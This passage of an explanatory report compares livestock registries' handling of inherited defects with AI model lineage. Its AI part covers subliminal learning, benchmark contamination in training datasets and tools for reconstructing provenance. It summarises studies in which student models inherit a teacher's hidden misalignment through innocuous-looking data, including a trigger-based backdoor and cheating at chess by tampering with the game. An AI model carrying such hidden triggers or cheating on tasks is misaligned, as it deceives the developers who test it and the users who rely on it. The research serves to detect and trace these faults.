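In a small breed, even culling only the carriers would remove many animals and leave the rest with fewer unrelated mates. *Identification of a Mutation Associated with Fatal Foal Immunodeficiency Syndrome* found that 82 of 214 Fell ponies, or 38%, carried a recessive mutation that kills foals. Carriers can also be common in breeds that aren't rare. *Distribution of the Warmblood Fragile Foal Syndrome Type 1 Mutation* (2020) found a different harmful recessive mutation in 11% of 1,610 warmbloods, a group of European sport horse breeds, with rates above 17%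 in both the Hanoverian and the Danish Warmblood.

Culling carriers would also have no natural end. The American Angus Association's *Genetic Conditions and Factors* acknowledges that geneticists increasingly find hundreds of mutations in every cattle breed. If breeders culled the carriers of each harmful variant they learned to detect, they would eventually have few animals left to breed from.

The case against keeping carriers is that every owner must manage them properly. A heifer in Australia delivered an affected calf in August 2021, according to another case report on Flock and Herd, although an Angus official had predicted in Ozarks Farm & Neighbor that the carriers would be gone within two or three years. Breeders had largely eliminated AM from herds that sell breeding stock, but this was a commercial herd, and its owner had bred the sire himself. Commercial farmers raise cattle for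 meat and don't need to register them, so a registry's rules affect them only through the bulls they buy.

The drop in the carrier rate is harder to measure. Angus Australia's *Update on the Trends of Angus Genetic Conditions* describes a considerable decline in AM and three other conditions since testing began. The American list of carriers can't be used to calculate a rate, because it covers only animals whose owners tested them, and most of those come from suspect families. The clearest measured decline under testing is still the fall in HH1 carriers among Holsteins after 2011.

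### Impressive and the muscle disease

Hyperkalaemic periodic paralysis (HYPP) is a muscle disease of horses that can cause twitching, weakness and, in severe cases, collapse and death. The mutation came from Impressive, a Quarter Horse stallion born in 1969 who became one of the leading sires of halter horses, which are judged on their build rather than ridden. The mutation is linked to heavy muscling, which show judges rewarded, so breeders who wanted winners were also selecting for the disease.

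HYPP is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a horse ill. AQHA writes N for the normal version of the gene and H for the harmful one. The same mating has quite different results for the two diseases:

| One parent has a single copy, the other has none | AM in cattle | HYPP in horses |
|---|---|---|
| Half the offspring, on average | No copies, healthy | N/N, healthy |
| The other half | One copy, healthy carrier | N/H, at risk of the disease |

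Mating carriers only to clear animals prevents every case of AM, but it still leaves half the foals of N/H horses at risk of HYPP. It also doesn't make the mutation less common. If N/H horses have as many foals as other horses and all their mates are N/N, the share of horses with the mutation stays the same from one generation to the next. If breeders use N/H horses more because they win prizes, the share rises.

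Vets reported the first cases of hyperkalemic periodic paralysis (HYPP) in the mid-1980s. Researchers linked the disease to the stallion Impressive in 1992, and a test became available the same year, as Meszoly recounts in *Halting HYPP in Quarter Horses*. Six years later the American Quarter Horse Association (AQHA) began printing a notice on the certificates of his descendants, recommending a test. It then made testing compulsory for foals that needed a DNA parentage check anyway, such as those conceived with frozen semen, but left it voluntary for the rest.

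In March 2004 AQHA's board voted to refuse registration to H/H foals, which have two copies of the HYPP mutation. It delayed the rule until 2007 because many members had already planned their matings. All descendants of Impressive born on or after 1 January 2007 would also need a parentage check and an HYPP test. Foals whose parents on the Impressive side had tested clear would be exempt. An AQHA official estimated that about 250 H/H horses were registered in early 2004, and that as many as 8,000 to 9,000 descendants would need testing in 2007.

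The ban on registering foals with two copies of the HYPP mutation (H/H) covers only a minority of the horses at risk. Two parents with one copy each (N/H) have an H/H foal a quarter of the time and an N/H foal half the time. If one parent has no copies (N/N), none of the foals are H/H. AQHA still registers N/H foals, though a horse with HYPP cannot move up to the main studbook from the Appendix, the section for crosses with Thoroughbreds and similar cases (AQHA, 2025). Since 2015, a stallion must also have results for a panel of genetic diseases on file before AQHA will register his new foals, but a bad result does not bar him from breeding.

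The Angus registry turns away healthy bulls that carry AM, while the Quarter Horse registry accepts horses that may fall ill with HYPP. The most likely explanation is that breeders lost calves to AM, whereas a heavily muscled horse with one copy of the HYPP mutation could win at shows. An AI developer would face a similar conflict if a teacher model's fault came with higher benchmark scores.

Neither defect stayed within one registry. Cross-breeding could spread AM to other cattle breeds. The Appaloosa Horse Club, which allows some Quarter Horse parents, requires an HYPP test for foals born since 2007 to a Quarter Horse with one or two copies of the mutation.

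### Registries did not prevent new defects

In June 2009, seven months after its policy on AM, the Angus association recognised a second lethal defect, NH, and traced it to GAR Precision 1680, the same popular bull that had spread AM. A descendant coded AMF, meaning free of AM, could still carry NH, because a clear result applies only to the defect tested. By September 2017 the association's policies covered six more conditions.

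The association treated some defects more leniently than others. Developmental duplication, in which some calves are born with extra limbs, often does little harm to those that survive birth. When the association recognised the condition in 2013, it labelled carriers but did not require testing. Northern Ag Network's *AAA Identifies New Genetic Condition* describes this change of approach. Even animals with two copies of the mutation can stay registered.

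New inherited defects have continued to be discovered since 2020. The inherited muscle weakness in Holstein calves was found after the breed had undergone routine DNA testing for more than a decade. In 2023, AQHA added another muscle disorder, myosin heavy chain myopathy, to its genetic test panel. The variant that causes it is present in 6.8% of Quarter Horses, according to *Humoral immune responses and adverse effects of inactivated West Nile virus*, a vaccine study. Stallions that have already been tested generally do not have to be retested when AQHA adds a disease, so older results may omit it.

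Registries could reduce the damage from defects nobody has found yet by limiting how widely breeders use any one animal. AQHA tried a mild limit in 2015. For horses born from that year on, breeders could use stored semen, eggs and embryos to produce registered foals for only two calendar years after the horse's death or sterilisation. In Show Horse Today's *Broadening the Gene Pool*, AQHA's president said the rule pointed towards "broadening the gene pool". AQHA later rescinded it. Opponents had argued that the rule was unfair to horses born after the cut-off and would deprive the breed of good genetics, according to Sports Illustrated (2026). A task force on genetic diversity is due to report to the 2027 convention, according to Tri-State Livestock News' *The “2-Year Rule”*.

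### What containment depended on

The Angus association could act quickly in 2008 because it already had everything it needed except the test and the detailed rules.

| Function | Its use against AM | What breeders would have faced without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | A registration number tied each test result to one animal | Results attached to the wrong animal, or lost when it was sold |
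| Recorded parents | The association found the common ancestor in days and cleared animals by pedigree | A separate test for every suspect animal |
| Stored samples | Beever tested bulls from semen that companies had kept | A wait for fresh samples, and no way to test many dead animals |
| A test | Breeders could separate carriers from their free relatives | The loss of whole lines, as with dwarfism |
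| Published status | Buyers could check a bull before using him | Reliance on the seller's word |
| Power over registration | Breeders had to test suspect calves to register them for breeding | Voluntary testing, which owners of valuable carriers could avoid |

The first five functions provide information. A registry's power over registration gives owners a reason to supply that information and act on it, even when doing so may cost them money. AQHA also requires the applicant to resolve any doubt about a horse's parentage. AI has no equivalent gatekeeper for lineage. A developer can publish a model without naming the models that generated its training data, and other developers can train on its outputs the same day.

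## Do defects pass from a teacher model to its students?

Defects pass from teacher models to their students. Some are visible in the text the student learns from, so a careful developer can filter them out. Others pass through data that contain no sign of them, usually when teacher and student share a base model. Researchers still disagree about how often this hidden inheritance would happen outside the laboratory.

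### Copying what is in the text

Training raises the probability that the student assigns to its teacher's text, whatever that text contains. A student of Mentor, the invented teacher model, would therefore learn Mentor's leap-year error along with the correct arithmetic. If a teacher refuses harmless questions about medicines or opens every answer with a compliment, its student will tend to do the same, because the refusals and compliments are in the training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) warns that students may also learn from passages that a teacher memorised from its developer's private training data.

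Filtering is harder when every answer is correct. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios that each ended in a decision. One version learned to accept harm to people, and the other learned to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen used only the correct answers to train students built on other base models, including IBM's Granite. They tested the students on management decisions that set an operational goal against a stated risk of harm to people. The table gives the share of these decisions in which each model avoided the harm.

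| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Student based on Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The training answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The difference was still in the text, but it was hard to see. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. The gap between the Qwen students fell less, from 27.7 to 19.6. A developer who has only downloaded the answers cannot find these positions, because that requires running both teachers on the same text.

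The effect depended on the combination of teacher and student models. A second pair of teachers, built on a Mistral model, produced almost no difference between their Granite students. Neither pair's students differed consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests, so the students had acquired a particular tendency rather than a general disregard for safety.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

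Cloud and colleagues went further and used training data with no connection to the trait at all. They named the result subliminal learning. The main experiment had five steps:

1. Take a model, in this case a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and turn it into a teacher by instructing it to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
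4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the paper. A student whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Both students had trained on lists of numbers, so the format of the data can't explain the difference.

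Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still produced harmful outputs. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes a more realistic version in which the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning passed a check for misalignment, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Preferences for animals also passed from teacher to student through computer code.

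Cloud and colleagues checked whether they had filtered badly by reading many examples themselves and asking language models to look for the hidden trait. Neither method reliably found the trait.

The trait usually failed to pass when the base models differed. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to students based on the same model, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. The trait also failed to pass between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). This is why the published condition includes "behaviourally matched" base models. Outsiders cannot tell from two product names whether the models meet this condition.

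### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the role of the base model. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Let L be a loss that falls as a model acquires the trait. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces L:

θ_T = θ₀ + εv, where v = −∇L(θ₀).

Here ε is the size of the step and v its direction. The step also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers, by approximately εJv. The matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight at θ₀. The student now takes one small step, of size η, to bring its outputs on those inputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises half the squared difference between their outputs, the student's step is approximately

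u = ηε JᵀJv,

and its overlap with the teacher's direction is

v · u = ηε‖Jv‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If Jv is not zero and the steps are small enough, L also falls for the student, so training it to match numbers slightly increases its preference for owls.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, illustrates this. Its number output is a + b and its owl output is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student with the same base that learns to match this number output raises both weights to 0.05, because they affect the output equally. Its owl output is now 0.05, half the teacher's, although nobody trained it on owls. If the student instead had a different base, whose owl output is a − b, the same training on numbers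 would leave its owl output at 0.

The theorem assumes identical starting weights, a single small training step for each model, and a student that learns to match the teacher's outputs. It gives the direction of the student's first step, but not how much of the trait the student will have after thousands of steps. A later theorem, in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), covers many steps. It assumes that the accumulated pushes towards the trait outweigh the other effects of training on it, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

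Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights but learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of training steps, its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

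Even with a shared start, a student inherits a trait only if the trait affects the outputs the student copies. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to recognise digits correctly but confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up about two fifths of its teacher's confusion. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, picked up almost none. In the theorem's terms, Jv was close to zero for the part of the teacher's change that concerned clothing.

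In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in language models to a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activity in one direction, and training on the numbers it generates shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Different models represent cats by different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them. The researchers could also roughly predict which preferences would pass. Preferences for animals such as raccoons and giraffes, which they couldn't induce by adding a steering vector, did not pass through numbers either.

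### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Many developers train models on text that another model has rephrased, though few train on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a preference through paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as software updates and microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

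| Teacher's favourite | Gain over a student of a neutral teacher |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points, possibly chance |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

In a second test, the teacher paraphrased sentences that were critical of its favourite animal, for instance calling dolphins vicious bullies. The paraphrases kept the insults, and a check found that the teacher that preferred dolphins had softened or reversed the criticism in only 0.3% of accepted paraphrases. The student's preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 points for eagles. The same dolphin sentences paraphrased by a neutral teacher produced no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins did not cause the rise.

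A developer who read this dataset would expect it to make a model dislike dolphins. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that wrote them, may work when inspecting the content fails. But their evidence is narrow, because they used one model as both teacher and student, and the trait passed on strongly for only two of the five animals.

### Does the effect depend on a cheap training method?

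In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argue that the effect comes from the way researchers trained the students. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted version is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

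where α sets the size of the correction. B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and A a short, wide one with r rows. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their students based on open models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company knows what method produced the stronger results with GPT-4.1.

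Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B at many ranks. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |

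Transfer generally rose with rank and then fell, peaking at a different rank for each animal. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, as Blank and colleagues also found.

The trait also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9% of the time without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by disabling the LoRA correction at a single word of the prompt, "Qwen". They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

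### Replies to the LoRA argument

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reproduced the rise and fall across ranks, then eliminated it. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank, models trained at the lowest ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. Models trained at high ranks or with full fine-tuning still did not, because they needed more data. With 250,000 examples, the trait passed at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning came close to the same level as the data grew towards a million examples. Repeating the original 10,000 examples 40 times transferred the trait less strongly than using 25,800 distinct examples twice.

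Full fine-tuning can therefore transmit a trait, contrary to the claim that only LoRA does. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. The dependence on prompts is a separate finding, which Feng didn't test.

Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related the teacher and student must be. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers released versions that differ in only one or two respects. In this table, "starting weights" means the random weights a model has before pretraining. A run counts as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

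| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four success rates are well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared base model. But transfer between different models was usually tiny, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after training so long that the student's general language ability got worse.

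Transfer between unrelated models is easier when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In the on-policy experiments, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this may be ordinary copying, because the teacher gave the word "bear" a raised probability at many positions and the student could learn from that even though the word was never written. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

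*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that favourable views of Catholicism, New York City and other subjects passed between model families through normal-looking text. A similar doubt applies here, because associations with the subject remained in such text after filtering, as Gisler and colleagues point out. The students may therefore have learned from faint but visible hints.

### From favourite animals to production models

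An AI developer would worry less about a fondness for owls, which is simple and harmless, than about hidden rules or a habit of cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traits pass from teacher to student, using Qwen models of up to 35 billion parameters. The teacher and student always shared the same base model.

| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
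|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the question contains a woman's name | Numbers | Trained to do so | 23.5% | 0.0% with men's names |
| Cheating at chess by tampering with the game | Numbers | 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. This matters for testing because the student behaved normally until the trigger appeared, and its training data contained neither the trigger nor any French. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer of a different backdoor, which made the teacher refuse requests. Students trained on the teacher's text picked up little of it, but those trained on the teacher's probabilities could pick up substantially more.

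None of these experiments reproduces how developers train commercial models. The students usually learned from one teacher with one planted trait, and most trained with LoRA on a small dataset. Commercial developers mix text from many sources and then train the model in several further stages, which could dilute a hidden signal until it has no effect. If full fine-tuning needs hundreds of thousands of different examples from one teacher to pass on a trait, small synthetic datasets may be fairly safe. Developers now generate pretraining datasets of billions or trillions of tokens, which are large enough to meet that requirement, but none of these studies trained a student at that scale.

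Distillation from probabilities is a more immediate concern, because it needs much less data and some developers already use it for their largest models. In a controlled setting, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) recovered the teacher's steering vector almost perfectly from hundreds of examples when the full probabilities were available. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. The DeepSeek and Nemotron models described earlier learned from teachers within the same organisation, and such teachers often share a base model with their student.

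### How far recessive inheritance fits

A teacher model's hidden trait usually appears in a student only if the student's base model matches the teacher's, much as a recessive defect appears in a calf only if both parents pass on the variant. A parent or model that looks healthy can still contribute to the harm.

In livestock, two carrier parents each contribute a copy of the defect, but a student's base model contributes none. It only has to be built in a way that lets training on the teacher's data move it towards the trait. A developer could therefore test the base model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still produce a faulty student. The dataset is the closest thing to a carrier. Inspection shows nothing wrong with it, and it may not harm students built on most base models, but it can pass the trait to a student built on a susceptible one.

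Unlike a gene variant, a hidden trait also doesn't have an even chance of being passed on. The preference for cats passed strongly at rank 8 and not at all at rank 256, with the same teacher and the same kind of data. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student can also change how much passes, so a model that passes on traits strongly may pick them up only weakly.

A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals from lists of 30, and measured which item on the list gained most in the student. A teacher told to love emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher's favourite gained most in 222 of 900 cases, far more than the 30 or so expected by chance, but a different item gained most in the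 other 678. A test for a hidden trait therefore has to cover related traits as well, unlike a test for HH1, the lethal Holstein haplotype, which looks for one known variant.

A trait that a student model inherits can weaken with later training, unlike a gene variant, but it may not disappear. Tang and Yen trained their student models further on examples of preferred and rejected answers, and the students avoided harm more often. The student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less than a student of the unmodified teacher given the same training. Training on examples of safe answers, another common remedy, made the students avoid harm less often.

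No one knows whether a hidden trait survives several generations of models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning looks at a single round of distillation, while research on model collapse looks at how quality declines over repeated rounds of training on model output. In *Beyond Owls*, students always fell short of their teachers, so a trait might fade from one model to the next, unlike a genetic mutation.

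### What the record must name

A dataset's record should identify the teacher and its base model, and a student's record should identify the student's base model. Both records are needed because the risk depends on how the two base models match. They should refer to specific weights, since products with different names, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, can have a common ancestor.

The record also needs to include the system prompt the teacher had while generating the data. In the owl experiment, the teacher was an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 with one extra instruction. A record that listed only the model would have been identical for the owl dataset and the harmless control dataset.

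With this information, a developer who learns of a fault in Mentor would know to test student A first, since only A shares Mentor's base model. B and C would still need testing. Tang and Yen found strong transfer from a Qwen teacher to a Granite student, so a different base model does not rule out an inherited fault, and B and C could also have copied visible errors. The Angus registry, by contrast, can clear a calf without a test if its pedigree rules out the deletion.

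Developers who test a student for inherited traits should use the system prompts from its training, since a trait may stay hidden under any other. They should measure the probabilities of possible answers as well as read the answers. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the student began to name cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more direct method, which identifies a hidden trait from the change that LoRA training made to the student's weights. The method works without the training data, but it requires the base model, so the developer has to know which one the student came from.

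## Can lineage be reconstructed from public documents?

Lineage can be partly reconstructed from public documents. In 2026, two research teams built large lineage graphs by having AI agents read the papers, web pages and code that developers publish with their datasets and models. The graphs exposed inherited defects that are hard to see from any single document. But they include only what developers disclosed, and the documents sometimes contradict each other or leave out details that a recall would need.

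### Tracing datasets to their sources

Li and colleagues started from 83 widely used post-training datasets covering maths, computer code, science and general subjects. Their system looks for the datasets that went into each one, then for the datasets that went into those, and so on. It stops when it reaches a dataset with no listed source or one released before 2020.

Several AI agents divide the work. The first reads a dataset's Hugging Face page and finds related papers, blog posts and code. Others fetch and summarise these. A third group picks out the datasets that the dataset's makers used to build it, ignoring any that appear only as a benchmark or for comparison. For each source, these agents record a supporting passage, their confidence in the link, and how the makers used the source, such as copying it whole or keeping its questions and having a teacher model write new answers.

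A final agent merges duplicate records and matches informal names to Hugging Face's unique identifiers. It deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. Human experts review the low-confidence links, so an agent's high-confidence mistakes could get through. The descriptions of how makers used a source are probably less reliable than the links. If the only description is that one dataset is "based on" another, the agent has to guess the method or record the source as copied in directly.

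The reconstructed lineage graph contained 430 datasets and 971 links. Maths datasets had an average depth of 2.92 links, compared with 1.05 for general datasets, because makers of maths datasets often refine earlier collections instead of gathering new material. The deepest dataset had nine layers of sources behind it.

### How benchmark questions reached Caco-1.3M

The training set Caco-1.3M contains Omni-Math problems that came from two other datasets, although its makers never included the benchmark itself. Li and colleagues found this by following the links in their graph and then searching each training set for the exact text of the problems.

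| Training set | Omni-Math problems found, out of 4,406 | Share of the benchmark | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 3,502 | 79.48% | Direct |
| Big-Math | 2,554 | 57.97% | Direct |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 | 37.95% | Through DeepScaleR and Big-Math |

If each leaked problem appears once, about one in 780 examples in Caco-1.3M comes from the benchmark, so someone reading through the set would be unlikely to notice the leak.

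The graph narrows the search to two sources, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, but can't show which of them supplied a particular problem. DeepScaleR contains 3,502 Omni-Math problems and Big-Math contains 2,554, for a total of 6,056. Omni-Math has only 4,406 problems, so at least 1,650 must be in both sources. A developer who removed all the DeepScaleR data could still have the shared problems from Big-Math.

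The true leakage may be higher than these figures, because a reworded problem would not count as an exact match. But a path in the graph doesn't prove that anything leaked. Li and colleagues traced TheoremQA, another benchmark, through Open-Platypus, OpenHermes-2.5 and WebInstructSub to DeepMath-103K. They measured leakage of 70.59% in Open-Platypus and 62.33% in OpenHermes-2.5, but list none for WebInstructSub or DeepMath-103K.

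The share of benchmark problems that a dataset passes on to its descendants varies widely. OpenHermes-2.5 inherited most of the TheoremQA problems in Open-Platypus. Light-R1, a maths dataset that traces back to DeepScaleR, contains only 2.77% of Omni-Math.

In all, Li and colleagues detected contamination from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. One benchmark, LiveCodeBench, tests programming and gains new problems over time. Two datasets contained problems from its fifth version, and one of the two contained 88.12% of that version's problems. A record that LiveCodeBench was removed from a dataset is therefore incomplete unless it includes the version.

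A source can also enter a dataset twice, just as the same bull can appear on both sides of a pedigree. Open-instruct-v1 combines Self-Instruct with Alpaca, which already drew on Self-Instruct. Counting only exact duplicates, Li and colleagues measured 46.48% redundancy in the combined dataset. They found redundancy above 1% in 17 of their 83 starting datasets. A fault in a duplicated source gets extra weight in training, and anyone removing it has to find every copy.

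### Adding the models

Adhikesaven and colleagues traced models as well as datasets. Their system, ModSleuth, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and reads only official sources. They applied it to four releases with unusually full documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face.

Current AI agents could already extract information from technical documents well. Adhikesaven and colleagues had more difficulty deciding what counts as a dependency, meaning a link from a model or dataset to something that shaped it. They distinguish two types:

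- A direct dependency affects the model's weights or training data. Examples are a teacher that wrote training examples, a model that filtered them, and software that turned scanned pages into text. The data used to train the filter counts too, and so on up the chain.
- An indirect dependency influences the developers' decisions without entering training, such as a model that grades test answers or a method taken from another paper.

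They leave out models that appear only for comparison and papers the developers merely cite. The distinction matters for a recall because a fault can reach the weights only through a direct dependency. A faulty grader of test answers could still lead developers to release the wrong version of a model, though.

The other difficulty was ambiguous names. A paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" when several models fit that description. ModSleuth therefore arranges possible identities from general to specific, in what Adhikesaven and colleagues call an identity lattice. The top level is the family, Olmo 3. The next levels add a size and then a training stage, and the last is a particular model that people can download. Each link attaches at the most specific level that the evidence supports. If one version of a model proved faulty, a developer whose record named only the family would have to treat that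 version as a possible source.

ModSleuth rejects any link without a supporting passage. When documents disagree, it flags the link for a separate audit, and people decide the cases that the audit can't resolve. For the main results, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the evidence for each link, searched the web for confirmation and classified the link as verified, refuted or unclear. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted only the verified links.

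### How much ModSleuth found

ModSleuth recovered 1,060 verified dependencies across the four releases. The best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro, recovered 314 when given the same task in a single prompt. The table compares ModSleuth with whichever of four such systems did best on each release.

| Release | Best general-purpose system | ModSleuth | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 91 | 305 | 8 links |
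| Nemotron 3 Super | 156 | 613 | 5 links |
| DR Tulu | 46 | 44 | 2 links |
| SmolLM3 | 77 | 98 | 3 links |

Almost all of the advantage came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have the most complicated histories. On DR Tulu, a single prompt to GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better.

Including links that ModSleuth found while investigating other models and datasets brings the total to 1,654. Of these, 1,191 are direct, made up of the 350 links through operations on training data and the 28 through weights mentioned earlier, plus 813 that connect a model to data it trained on. For each release, 75% to 82% of the links lead to something made by an outside organisation, so a developer's own files could not contain the whole history.

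The evidence was also scattered. About two-thirds of the 9,112 links in the full graph, which includes related models outside the four releases' ancestry, had support from only one type of document. Nearly a quarter appeared only in code. The Olmo 3 paper, for example, describes one set of training data in general terms, but a training script lists files whose names identify GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as sources.

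ModSleuth also found benchmarks used in training. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, appeared in 43 training links and 25 evaluation links. Many such links involve the benchmark's separate training questions or material derived from it, so they don't prove that test answers leaked. Developers also disagree about which uses of benchmarks in training are acceptable. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and reported the model's score on that benchmark. For Nemotron-Cascade, it removed training examples from every code repository in the benchmark.

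### From Llama's ratings to SmolLM3

Llama does not appear on SmolLM3's page as a source, but Adhikesaven and colleagues traced part of its training data back to a Llama model. Anyone can repeat the search by reading three pages in turn:

| Page | What it adds to the chain |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face trained the model on FineMath, among other datasets |
| FineMath | A classifier selected the web pages in FineMath |
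| FineMath classifier | The classifier learned from ratings that a Llama model generated |

The Llama model rated about a million web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in studying maths. Hugging Face trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, used it to score a much larger collection, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. Removing duplicates left 21.4 million pages containing 34 billion tokens. Llama's ratings had also shaped the larger collection, because an earlier classifier trained on them had selected websites where at least 10% of pages scored 2 or more on a shorter scale.

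In this process, Llama could have passed on a trait through its ratings, but not through its choice of words, because it did not write FineMath's pages. If Llama gave high ratings to pages with a particular mistake, the classifier could have learned to keep such pages, and SmolLM3 would have seen more of them. The classifier copies Llama's ratings imperfectly. In sorting pages above and below the threshold, it scored 87% on F1, a measure that takes account of both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages.

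Hugging Face's public pages conflict about which model produced the ratings at the start of the chain. The *FineMath* page names Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the *FineMath classifier* page names Llama-3-70B-Instruct and links to that older model on Hugging Face. Adhikesaven and colleagues also name the older model. The conflict remains unresolved even though the same organisation made the classifier, the dataset and SmolLM3.

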